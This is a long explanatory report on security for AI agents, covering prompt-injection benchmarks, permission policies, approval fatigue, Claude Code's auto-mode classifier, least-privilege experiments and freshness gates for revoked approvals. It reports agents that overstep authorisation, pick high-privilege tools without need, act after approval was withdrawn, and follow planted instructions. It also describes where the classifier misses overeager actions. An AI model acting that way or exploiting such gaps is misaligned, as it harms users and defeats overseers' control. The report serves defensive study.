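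The gateway also blocked seven calls that would have helped the attacker, including payments and two password changes, so models can attempt harmful actions even when the attack success rate is zero. Resisting attacks can also keep a model from finishing the user's task. Fable 5 completed none of the users' tasks under attack, with or without the gateway.

AgentDojo's standard attacks are old and widely known, and Li and colleagues think that many newer models have probably trained on them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack in AgentDojo but followed the attacker in 12.9% of undefended runs on *Trident*'s new benchmark. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks automatically. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a filter reduced the success rate of the standard attacks to zero, but the generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. The filter also cut utility from 89.5% to 54.4%.

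Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7, the attack success rate is about 0.1% for a single attempt but 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. A rule that allows payments only to the landlord blocks payments to anyone else, no matter how many times an attacker tries.

Models are also much less reliable when an attack looks like an ordinary request from someone who lacks the authority to make it. Kodathala gave 15 models eight such scenarios, based on incidents with real agents, and ran each scenario five times. A model failed a scenario if it made the dangerous call even once. Fable 5 refused in all eight. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each refused in four, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each refused in three.

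The gateway blocked every dangerous call in these scenarios because its policy reserved the tools for the account's owner. It identifies the owner by a cryptographic signature on each message, so just claiming the owner's approval in a message has no effect. Kodathala acknowledges that a rule against using a tool predictably prevents its use. The result is still useful because the protection was the same for all 15 models, while the models' own judgement varied widely. The signature doesn't help when the owner's agent reads a planted instruction, because the agent then acts with the owner's authority. In that case, only the rules on arguments limit the damage.

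A stricter rule can still allow new payees. *Trident* describes a template that an administrator writes in advance, such as one payment of up to $5,000 to an account in the company's supplier records. The agent can learn from an email which supplier to pay, but it must take the account number from the records. An attacker who writes the email can at worst redirect the payment to another approved supplier or inflate the amount up to the limit. Someone still has to add each new supplier to the records before the agent can pay them.

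## Who decides what an agent needs

An enforcement point can apply a policy perfectly and still let an agent do harm, because the policy may be wrong. In Alhindi's experiment, seL4 blocked every function outside the policy, but the agent could still pay an attacker by calling a function the policy allowed. Somebody has to decide what a task needs, and this is often harder than enforcing the decision.

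### Two ways to get a policy wrong

Over-permission is access that a policy grants but the task doesn't need. Under-permission is access that the task needs but the policy doesn't grant, and it stops the agent from finishing the work.

To fix the failing test, the agent has to read the repository, edit the faulty source file, run the tests and save a report in `test-results`. A policy for this task can easily be over-permissive and under-permissive at the same time. It is over-permissive if it lets the agent read the developer's whole home folder, which also contains the cloud credential file. It is under-permissive if it doesn't let the agent write to `test-results`, because the test run will then end in an error even if the repair is correct.

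A developer can't write the ideal policy for an agent fixing a bug without first finding the cause, because the cause determines which permissions the agent needs. If the bug is in the project's own code, the agent needs to edit one file. If an outdated library is to blame, it needs access to the package registry and permission to change the project's list of dependencies.

As Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out, people complain when they are wrongly denied access but rarely notice excess access, so policies tend to become more permissive. There are four main ways to set the minimum access an agent needs.

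| Method | In the failing-test example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes the policy | The developer lists folders, commands and hosts before the agent starts | Narrow rules take effort and foresight |
| A person approves each request | The developer clicks "allow" for each command | Attention declines as requests accumulate |
| A model infers it from the task | A model reads "fix the failing test" and works out which access that implies | The model can misread the task |
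| The agent asks for more when needed | The agent begins with read access and requests write access after finding the bug | The agent may ask for more than it needs |

Many products combine these approaches. In Progent, for instance, a model writes the policy and proposes updates, but any update that adds permissions requires approval.

### Rules that people write

A person can write rules before the agent has read anything an attacker controls, which is an advantage, but the rules people write are often very broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. It puts the share allowing every command at 5%, and the share allowing any script in a language such as Python at another 43%. The second kind of rule is broader than it looks, because a Python script can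 also delete files or contact a server.

Rules also work only if they settle whether an action is allowed. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging an airport trip. Seven of these went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

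One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only the actions that a model referred to them. The third group first wrote four rules, on spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private information, and could set each to "allow", "ask" or "never".

The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided everything and 54% in the group helped by a model. Of the 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", which postponed the decision. When prompted, participants approved 133 of 199 excessive actions. Writing rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but did not reliably save time once the minutes spent on the rules were included.

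After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the first group was statistically reliable. Some of the approvals also may not have been mistakes. All 31 participants with an "ask" rule for calling the airport to confirm a flight approved the call, and many users would probably be glad of it. Even so, the result counts against the idea that people are better protected just because they wrote the rules themselves.

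### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. People often cite such figures as evidence of approval fatigue, in which users stop reading requests because there are so many.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer catches dangerous requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves the other 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but on average catches only about one of the dangerous ones. To distinguish the two, a researcher has to know which requests were dangerous.

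Anthropic ran that kind of test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew it was a study but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

This is much better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate. But the exact figure may not apply to ordinary work, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own automated check.

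Better information might help people decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do to the files. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever that script contains. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be ordinary disagreements about how to do the work, but they show that users don't approve everything by reflex.

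Another remedy is to ask users for approval less often. Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because commands that stay within its limits no longer need approval. Experienced users also reduce prompts by approving actions automatically, which they do about twice as often as new users, but they interrupt the agent more often while it works. They have to notice when something is going wrong, which gets harder with several agents running at once.

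### What developers report

Surveys can show how people think they handle approvals. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 coding agent users. Most lived in the United States, and the median respondent had used agents for 12 months.

The researchers asked about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secrets. Sixty-four percent of respondents often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet and outside services.

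People who check an agent's code carefully do not necessarily check its actions. Among the 105 respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. Code review can't make up for approving actions without close review, because a command can send a credential to a stranger without changing any of the project's code.

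Of the respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey took place at a single point in time, and something else may explain both the awareness and the approvals, so the result doesn't show that awareness makes people careless.

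The sample was not representative, and respondents reported their behavior from memory. The researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because respondents had finished too quickly, so they may have lost some honest answers. They also did not ask about allowlists, which determine what kinds of requests a user sees. Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable.

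For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and said this defeated the purpose of working faster.

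Respondents did distinguish between requests. Most (77%) looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 67% were less likely to approve requests that didn't fit the task. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access, which helps prevent damage to files but would still let an agent read the cloud credential file.

### Auto mode

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a model handles most approvals. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company released it as a research preview in March 2026. In August, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

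Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which tools that only read or search can run without a check, as can edits inside the project folder. The user's own narrow rules still apply, but auto mode suspends broad ones, such as a rule allowing any Python script. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that judges whether the user authorised the action.

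The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous, or the results of tool calls, which might contain planted instructions. So it can't check facts the agent found while working. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or made it up.

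A fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same information more carefully. Anthropic tested the stages on employees' tool calls, on artificial attempts to leak data, and on real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised.

| | Harmless calls blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Leaks missed (of 1,000) |
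|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Auto mode therefore catches about 83% of overeager actions, though with only 52 examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 91%. Without the second stage, the system would block one harmless call in twelve, which would constantly disrupt the agent's work. But the second stage also lets more harmful actions through.

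In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to a project), and Claude might overwrite the project's shared history. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. A model that infers permissions from a sentence can easily infer more than the user granted.

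Auto mode blocked far more of the dangerous commands in the test than the human testers did. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so adding their review to auto mode would have helped very little.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users choose their own mode, so differences in their projects or habits might explain part of the gap. In a separate test of prompt injection, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. The success rate was only 0.09% with permission checks turned off, so the test provides little evidence of what auto mode adds.

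When auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who had turned off permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who actually reviews every action. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

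### Inferring permissions before the task begins

Auto mode evaluates actions one at a time and leaves the agent's existing access unchanged. A model could instead read the task beforehand and withhold every permission the task doesn't seem to need.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests this approach on 600 artificial office tasks from six departments of an invented company. Each task has a label listing which of 15 permissions it needs, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. The system starts with a fixed limit on each department's permissions. A small language model, trained on 500 of the tasks, then predicts which permissions a particular task needs, and the agent gets only the predicted permissions that fall within the department's limit. A few other rules forbid risky combinations of permissions.

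Noyan weights the permissions by risk. Four are worth 3 points each, eight are worth 2 and three are worth 1, so an agent with all 15 has 31 points. The department limits removed an average of 8.65 points over the 100 test tasks, or 27.9% of the total. Adding the model's predictions raised this to 26.15 points, or 84.4%.

These percentages somewhat overstate the system's performance. They count every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. They also use a baseline of all 15 permissions, which few companies would give one agent. Compared with the department limits, a more realistic baseline, the model removed 78% of the remaining risk.

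Noyan measures two error rates, which matter as much as the reduction. Overshoot is the share of tasks that receive at least one unnecessary permission, and undershoot is the share that lack at least one they need.

| Model that predicts permissions | Overshoot | Undershoot |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained for the job | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples | 42% | 11% |

The small model is safer, but Claude Haiku interrupts less work. Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for practical use that included undershoot below 10%, and no version met all of it. A system that leaves one task in five without a permission it needs will send many requests back to people, which could bring back approval fatigue.

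A better model might not solve the problem. Permission to read a database accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants. It covers both harmless and confidential tables, so a task that needs only the harmless ones also gets access to the confidential ones. Noyan recommends dividing such permissions more finely before improving the model.

The rules against risky combinations removed nothing further when the model was working. When Noyan took the model away, they reduced the risk in three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Most of those tasks needed only one permission from the forbidden pair. The agent held the other because its department did, and the rule then removed the one it needed. Checking combinations only when the agent tries to use them should avoid this, although Noyan hasn't tested it.

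All the tasks were legitimate, so the experiment doesn't measure resistance to attack. Someone who can alter a task's description may be able to make the model grant more permissions. In the failing-test example, the permissions should be based on the developer's request, not on an issue description that a stranger wrote.

### Agents that choose more access than they need

An agent with more than one suitable tool could limit its own access by choosing the least powerful. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this without being told to, using 11 models and 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools that could all do the job, three with low privileges and three with higher ones. For example, an agent answering a question about a calendar might choose a tool that reads the calendar or one that opens the user's whole workspace,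 including email and files.

The low-privilege tools also produced temporary errors, such as failed connections, that had nothing to do with permissions. The right response was to retry or use another low-privilege tool. The researchers counted a failure if the agent used a high-privilege tool within five turns before trying every low-privilege tool.

Six of the 11 models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest failure rate, at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The tested models are no longer the newest, and their failure rates vary so much that a developer would need to test the particular model in use.

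Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in five scenarios, after one low-privilege tool failed in 13, and after two failed in 35. More access doesn't repair a broken connection, and an agent that mistakes an ordinary fault for a lack of permission will also ask for permissions it doesn't need.

Instructions to prefer low privileges and retry before escalating reduced excessive privilege, but less so once tools began to fail. General safety training greatly reduced two models' willingness to carry out harmful requests but did not reliably reduce excessive privilege. Its rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other.

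Training aimed at this habit worked better. Yang and colleagues first trained models on examples of good tool choices, then rewarded them in simulation for finishing tasks with low-privilege tools. Qwen3-8B's rate of unnecessary access fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on tests of general ability. The trained model still used unnecessary access in more than a quarter of scenarios, so the limit has to come from outside the model.

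### Extra access with a price and a time limit

An agent normally isn't told how much access each of its options would involve. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes deducting extra access from a budget that refills over time. Under this system, called elastic least privilege, an agent has a small baseline of permissions and can request more within an envelope, the outer limit set by its owner. A ceiling forbids certain combinations of permissions regardless of how much budget remains.

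Extra access is also leased for a limited time, so it ends even if nobody withdraws it. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The longest lease is 60 minutes divided by the weight, which is 60 minutes for read access and 20 for write access. An agent can give either back early and stop paying.

The price per minute is

cost = s × Σ (h × w)

where w is the weight of each extra permission, h is a surcharge for repeated requests, and s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. The ceiling in the example forbids an agent to combine untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change things. With one of the three present, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses the third.

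Their worked example resembles the failing test. A coding agent must repair a failing build in a public repository. Its baseline already lets it read public issues, which strangers can write, so s starts at 1.5. The agent requests read access to the code at minute 40, finds the fault, and requests write access at minute 46. Writing to a public repository adds the second element, and the second request carries a surcharge of about 22%. At minute 52, the agent has finished and returns both permissions.

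| Minutes | Extra access | Cost per minute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–46 | Read | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 9 |
| 46–52 | Read and write | 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3) ≈ 14 | 84 |

The total for the repair is 93 units. If the agent had requested both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, the total would have been 12 × 20 = 240 units, and the agent would have held write access for more than three times as long.

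In a second example, a planted instruction tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories before the remaining budget is too small for a ninth. The ceiling blocks its attempt to publish because the session has already combined untrusted text with private data, and the block stays in place after the read access ends. The owner receives one request for 22 more repositories instead of 22 separate prompts, and a request that large is hard to mistake for routine work.

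These figures come from an illustrative simulation. Nobody has yet shown that agents would respond to the prices, and an agent might ignore them or save units by doing the job badly. The limits would still hold if all the agent's access goes through the system and untrusted and sensitive material is labeled correctly. The ceiling would block some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project, unless the owner granted an exception.

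People still set the envelope, the ceiling and the weights. If an agent keeps leasing the same permission, the system suggests adding it to the baseline, and the owner decides whether to do so. A budget limits how much access an agent holds and for how long, but not how much harm it does in that time, and a leak can take seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend either using the ceiling to forbid access whose misuse can't be undone or requiring approval for each use.

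## Gating actions by how fresh the trust state is

Approving each use of a risky permission doesn't help if the approval is out of date by the time the agent acts. While the work is under way, a reviewer may withdraw the approval, an administrator may cancel the agent's credential, or the company may tighten its policy. A freshness gate checks for these changes before allowing the action.

### The gap between checking and acting

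Security engineers call this kind of flaw time-of-check to time-of-use. A program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts on the old result. For example, a folder might be swapped for a link after a harness has checked the path. Agents lengthen the time between the check and the action because they wait for approvals, hand work to other agents and leave jobs in queues. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a message still waiting to be sent when its recipient's contact details change.

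*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a failure of this kind in software that manages approvals for several agent sessions. One session had approval to write to a file, but a second session saved a newer version of the file before the write ran. The software confirmed that the first session's user, path, operation and permission were all valid, then let that session overwrite the newer version. Nobody had revoked the approval, but it was for the older version. The researchers' fix compares the file's current version with the approved one, and it blocked all 160 conflicting writes in a controlled test.

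Widely used products have had similar flaws. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories for flaws, all now fixed, in Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw. In five, an approval survived a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval didn't cover what the product executed. For instance, some products had displayed a command without all its arguments. Each fix checks one missing fact, usually when the action runs.

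*When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that keeping stored approvals in effect after the context that justified them has ended makes attacks on agents more likely to succeed.

Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) places only two of 39 papers in this category. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, finds many ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to revoke them or let them expire.

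### Agents often miss the change

Santos-Grueiro tested whether capable agents notice, on their own or with help, that an approval no longer holds. The test used five models and 18 tasks that changed lasting records. The instructions allowed each change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the person who owned the approval withdrew it, or one of the conditions changed. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how often the agent went ahead without authority, out of 36 runs unless stated otherwise.

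| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider refused the rest. Without a signal, the agent had no way to see some changes, so it could hardly have avoided the mistake. But in 14 of the 36 runs, the agent's ordinary tools could have revealed the change, and the first four models still went ahead in 8 to 13 of those 14.

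A clear notice almost solved the problem for the three strongest models. The status tool helped only if the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status after the change in 34 runs, and Sonnet 5.5 did so in 12. A notice can also come too late, as in 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, where the model had requested the final change together with its preparation.

Ordinary measures of success don't reveal these failures. Santos-Grueiro also used three tasks from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, and revoked the agent's permission just before its first change. Four of the five models made the change anyway in every run, and they received full marks because scoring is based only on the final database.

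### Usage control, zero trust and remote attestation

The idea of rechecking permissions is older than AI agents. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) traces it to usage control, an access control model in which authorization continues while a resource is in use. If a relevant fact changes, the system decides again and can end the use.

Zero-trust architecture applies similar reasoning to company networks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology set it out in SP 800-207 in 2020. The system evaluates a request using what is known about the requester, the resource and the circumstances, even when the request comes from inside the network. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) extends this to agents that delegate work to one another.

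All such systems need a way to tell whether information is current. RFC 9334, a 2023 document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, covers this for remote attestation, in which one computer gives another evidence of its condition. It describes three methods:

- The evidence carries a timestamp, which works if the two computers' clocks agree.
- The checking computer sends a nonce, an unpredictable value used once, and the evidence must include it. The evidence therefore can't be older than the request.
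- A central service periodically sends everyone a new epoch identifier. Evidence with an old identifier is stale.

Freshness gates for agents borrow the timestamps and epochs. They also use nonces, but mainly to stop anyone from using the same approval twice.

### How the gate decides

Khan and Syed give a step-by-step procedure for deciding on each request, and Santos-Grueiro adds a rule for the moment of action. Combined and simplified, the algorithm is:

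```text
collect every record that this action depends on
for each record:
    refuse if it is missing or its source cannot be verified
    refuse if it is older than the policy allows
    refuse if it names a version that is no longer current
refuse if the records do not all support the same approval
in one indivisible step:
    repeat the checks whose answers may have changed
    carry out the action
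```

For example, the agent might ask at one o'clock to install the library whose approval the security team withdrew at noon. The policy might require a current approval for that exact version of the library, a security scan from the past day, and a valid credential for the agent. The scan and the credential pass, but the agent has version 1 of an approval record that is now at version 2, so the gate refuses the installation.

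The gate refuses an action if the approval service is down. Khan and Syed class a required record as "unavailable" if it is missing, unverifiable or too old, and by default they deny any action that depends on it. Treating missing updates as a sign that nothing is wrong would let an attacker get past the gate by blocking warnings. OpenAI's 35-second halt system follows the same rule when it can't confirm a job's permission.

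The records can also concern other agents. In Khan and Syed's main example, a user delegates a task to agent A, which passes part of it to B, which passes part of that to C. Agent C may read and write a resource, but under the policy, A's condition matters only for writing.

| Record of agent A's condition | C may read | C may write |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | Yes |
| Degraded | Yes | No |
| Missing or stale | Yes | No |

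C's credential is the same in all three rows, so a system that checked only C would permit the write every time. These are worked cases, not measurements. Khan and Syed acknowledge that a delayed or unreachable record stops legitimate work. Limiting the requirement to actions that depend on a record, as the policy does here for writing, keeps an outage from stopping everything.

An operator also needs to know why the gate refused. Santos-Grueiro's CommitGate returns one result when a record is missing and another when the records are complete but out of date. A missing record may mean that a service needs repair, while out-of-date records usually mean that the agent needs a new approval or should stop.

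A stale record can pass a check that looks only at its content. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) tests this with agents that manage computer networks and must provide evidence that a task succeeded. In 27 cases, the evidence came from the wrong router, was a substitute for the real record, or dated from before a fault. A content-only check accepted all 27, while a gate that also checked origin and freshness rejected them. The cases are repeats of three recorded tasks, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how often it would matter in practice.

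### Current records that don't belong together

Santos-Grueiro uses the example of an agent trying to update a support ticket to explain the rule that all records must support the same approval.

1. A manager gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7.
2. Someone edits the ticket, which is now at version 8.
3. The manager gives approval 4 for version 8, then revokes it. Nobody revokes approval 3.

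A simple gate might check for a live approval and find approval 3, then check for a record that names the ticket's current version and find the one issued with approval 4. Both records are genuine and current, so the gate allows the update, even though no live approval covers version 8.

CommitGate prevents this by requiring each record to carry the identifier of the approval it supports. Approval 3 then fails because its version is old, and approval 4 fails because the manager revoked it. Santos-Grueiro has machine-checked proofs that an accepted request always has a live approval given at the current version. The proofs assume that the services issuing the records are honest, that they never reuse an identifier, and that the policy requires a version record.

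### Making the check and the action one step

A correct check is no use if someone revokes the approval just after it and the action still runs. The gate therefore needs to be at the last point where the system can still withhold the action, and nothing must be able to change between the check and the action.

This is fairly easy when one service holds both the approval and the resource the agent is trying to change. The service can lock the records while it checks them and makes the change. It can also use a conditional write, such as "save this only if the ticket is still at version 7", which the database carries out as a single operation.

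It is harder when the approval is in one service and the ticket is in another, because neither can lock the other's records. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service checks the approval and issues a reservation, which is a short-lived, single-use permission for that exact change. The ticket service accepts the reservation and makes the change in one step. But if the manager revokes the approval after the reservation goes out, the reservation still works until it expires. The services' clocks may also disagree slightly, so if each is within ε of the true time and the reservation lasts for τ, the ticket service could accept it up to τ + 2ε after it was issued. Immediate revocation would need a revocable reservation or closer coordination between the services.

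Santos-Grueiro tried the one-step check on coding agents that fixed a bug, tested the repair and published it. The release owner silently revoked permission to publish to the live system. When nothing checked that permission at the moment of publication, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 published in all 12 of their runs. With the check, none of the 12 publications went through. A refusal need not end the task if the agent has an authorized alternative. In 11 of those runs, the agent published instead to a test system, which the instructions allowed under a separate permission.

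### Four limits on an old permission

Permissions can go out of date in several ways, so designers use several kinds of limit.

| Limit | When the permission stops working | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | At a set time | It survives a revocation until then |
| Version number | When the approval, policy or file it names has a newer version | The gate must have the current version |
| Single-use pass | After one action | It may already be out of date at its first use |
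| Use count | After n actions, when the agent must renew it | The agent can use up what remains after a revocation |

Time limits are the most familiar option, and timed elevation, such as the leases in elastic least privilege, depends on them. Checking a time limit requires no contact with the service that issued the permission, so it adds little overhead, but someone has to guess how long the task will take.

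An event can also end a permission. In *Lingering Authority*, a coding agent must carry a new timeout setting from one source file into a second. It starts with access to the first file and its tests. When it reaches the second file, it requests access under an existing rule, and the system grants it. The system revokes this access as soon as that subtask is finished. If the agent tries to use it again, the system refuses, however little time has passed. The method depends on correctly recognising when a subtask has ended.

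### An order approved under epoch 41

Shajari's design, Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization, uses version numbers to handle a change that would not show up as an edit to the policy. In the example, an agent trades on a financial market, and its owner sets an upper limit on what it may do. Within that limit, the system uses evidence such as test results to determine what the agent may do at present.

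Shajari distinguishes between whether evidence is valid, meaning genuine and unexpired, and whether it is applicable, meaning that current conditions match those it was gathered under. If a trading agent was tested in a calm market, the test remains valid when prices start to swing wildly, but it no longer applies. It therefore no longer justifies letting the agent trade freely, even though neither the agent nor the policy has changed.

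Each time the agent's permitted actions change, the system increases a counter called the authority epoch. Suppose the trading limit falls from $50,000 to $10,000 while an order is waiting. (The amounts are only for illustration.)

| Step | Current epoch | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | The system authorizes a $30,000 order, marks it "41" and puts it in a queue |
| 2 | 42 | New evidence lowers the limit to $10,000, so the epoch advances |
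| 3 | 42 | A program takes the order from the queue, and the gate refuses it because 41 is not 42 |
| 4 | 42 | The agent may apply again, and the system judges the order from the beginning under the new limit |

A program that treated everything in the queue as already approved would have sent the order at step 3. The gate only compares two numbers, so it doesn't need to work out what changed or whether the change matters to this order. The drawback is that a $5,000 order from epoch 41 must also go back for authorization, even though it fits the new limit.

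If the system reviews new evidence and the agent's permitted actions don't change, the epoch stays the same and queued orders remain valid. Some changes affect only a single action, such as a manager withdrawing approval for one trade. Shajari provides an optional second version number for these, so that they don't invalidate every other order.

The security organisation OWASP lists a similar failure called Workflow Authorization Drift. A purchasing agent gets authorization for a purchase, the user's spending limit then drops, and the purchase goes ahead under the old authorization.

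Shajari's prototype rejected out-of-date orders before they reached a simulated broker. The tests covered only trading, and the check ran at a local gateway, so an order could still go out of date before reaching the broker. The design also depends on someone noticing that conditions have changed. Until the system receives that information, the epoch stays at 41 and the gateway accepts the old order.

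### How many actions follow a revocation

A minute's delay in revoking a person's access rarely matters because people act slowly. Someone who makes one request per second can make only 60 more in that minute. Software agents can act hundreds or thousands of times faster. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) calculates how many unauthorized actions each kind of limit allows.

Let v be the number of actions the agent takes per unit of time. In the worst case for a time limit, the revocation comes immediately after the agent receives a credential with lifetime T. The agent never contacts the issuer during that time, so it continues until the credential expires:

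actions after revocation ≤ v × T

The issuer could instead send out a cancellation at once. If the message takes time d to arrive, the agent continues for that long:

actions after revocation ≤ v × d

Now suppose the credential allows n actions, after which the agent must ask for a new one. If the agent has used k of them when the revocation comes, it has n − k left. It then asks for a renewal and the issuer refuses:

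actions after revocation ≤ n − k ≤ n

Speed doesn't appear in the last formula. A faster agent reaches the limit sooner but can't go past it.

In March 2026, Parakhin simulated these rules. One agent updated customer records at 100 actions per tick, the simulation's unit of time, and the issuer revoked the agent's access at the start.

| Rule | Calculation | Actions after revocation |
|---|---|---|
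| Credential lasts 60 ticks | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
| Agent checks its status every 23 ticks | 100 × (1 + 23) | 2,400 |
| Issuer sends a cancellation that takes 5 ticks to arrive | 100 × 5 | 500 |
| Credential allows 50 actions | 50 | 50 |

The simulated agent works at a constant speed, so the results had to match the formulas. They confirm the arithmetic but give little evidence of how a real system would behave. The 120-fold difference between the first row and the last also depends on the chosen settings. A credential lasting half a tick would also have allowed 50 actions. Whatever the settings, the advantage of a use count is that it can be set without predicting the agent's speed.

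That advantage disappears for slow agents. In a second scenario, ten agents at a bank each had an even chance of acting in any tick. Immediate cancellation allowed about 15 unauthorized actions on average, a time limit about 30, and a use count about 32. With a limit of 50 actions and a credential lifetime of 60 seconds, the count sets a smaller maximum than the time limit only for agents faster than about 0.8 actions per second. A count alone also lets an idle agent keep its remaining actions indefinitely. A credential with both limits allows no more than the smaller of n and v × T actions, so it works for both fast and slow agents.

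The bound of n applies to each credential separately. If an agent has passed its authority to nine others, and all ten have their own limit of 50 actions, they could take 500 actions in total after a revocation.

None of the formulas measures harm. Fifty actions could mean 50 corrected phone numbers or 50 deleted databases, and an agent under an attacker's control could choose the most damaging ones. Revocation also can't take back data an agent has already read. For irreversible actions, the sensible limit is one action per check.

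### What frequent checking costs

An agent whose credential allows n actions contacts the issuer once every n actions. If a renewal takes as long as one action, renewals add 1/n to the work. Parakhin gives 2% for n = 50 and 10% for n = 10. Checking every action would add 100% by the same formula.

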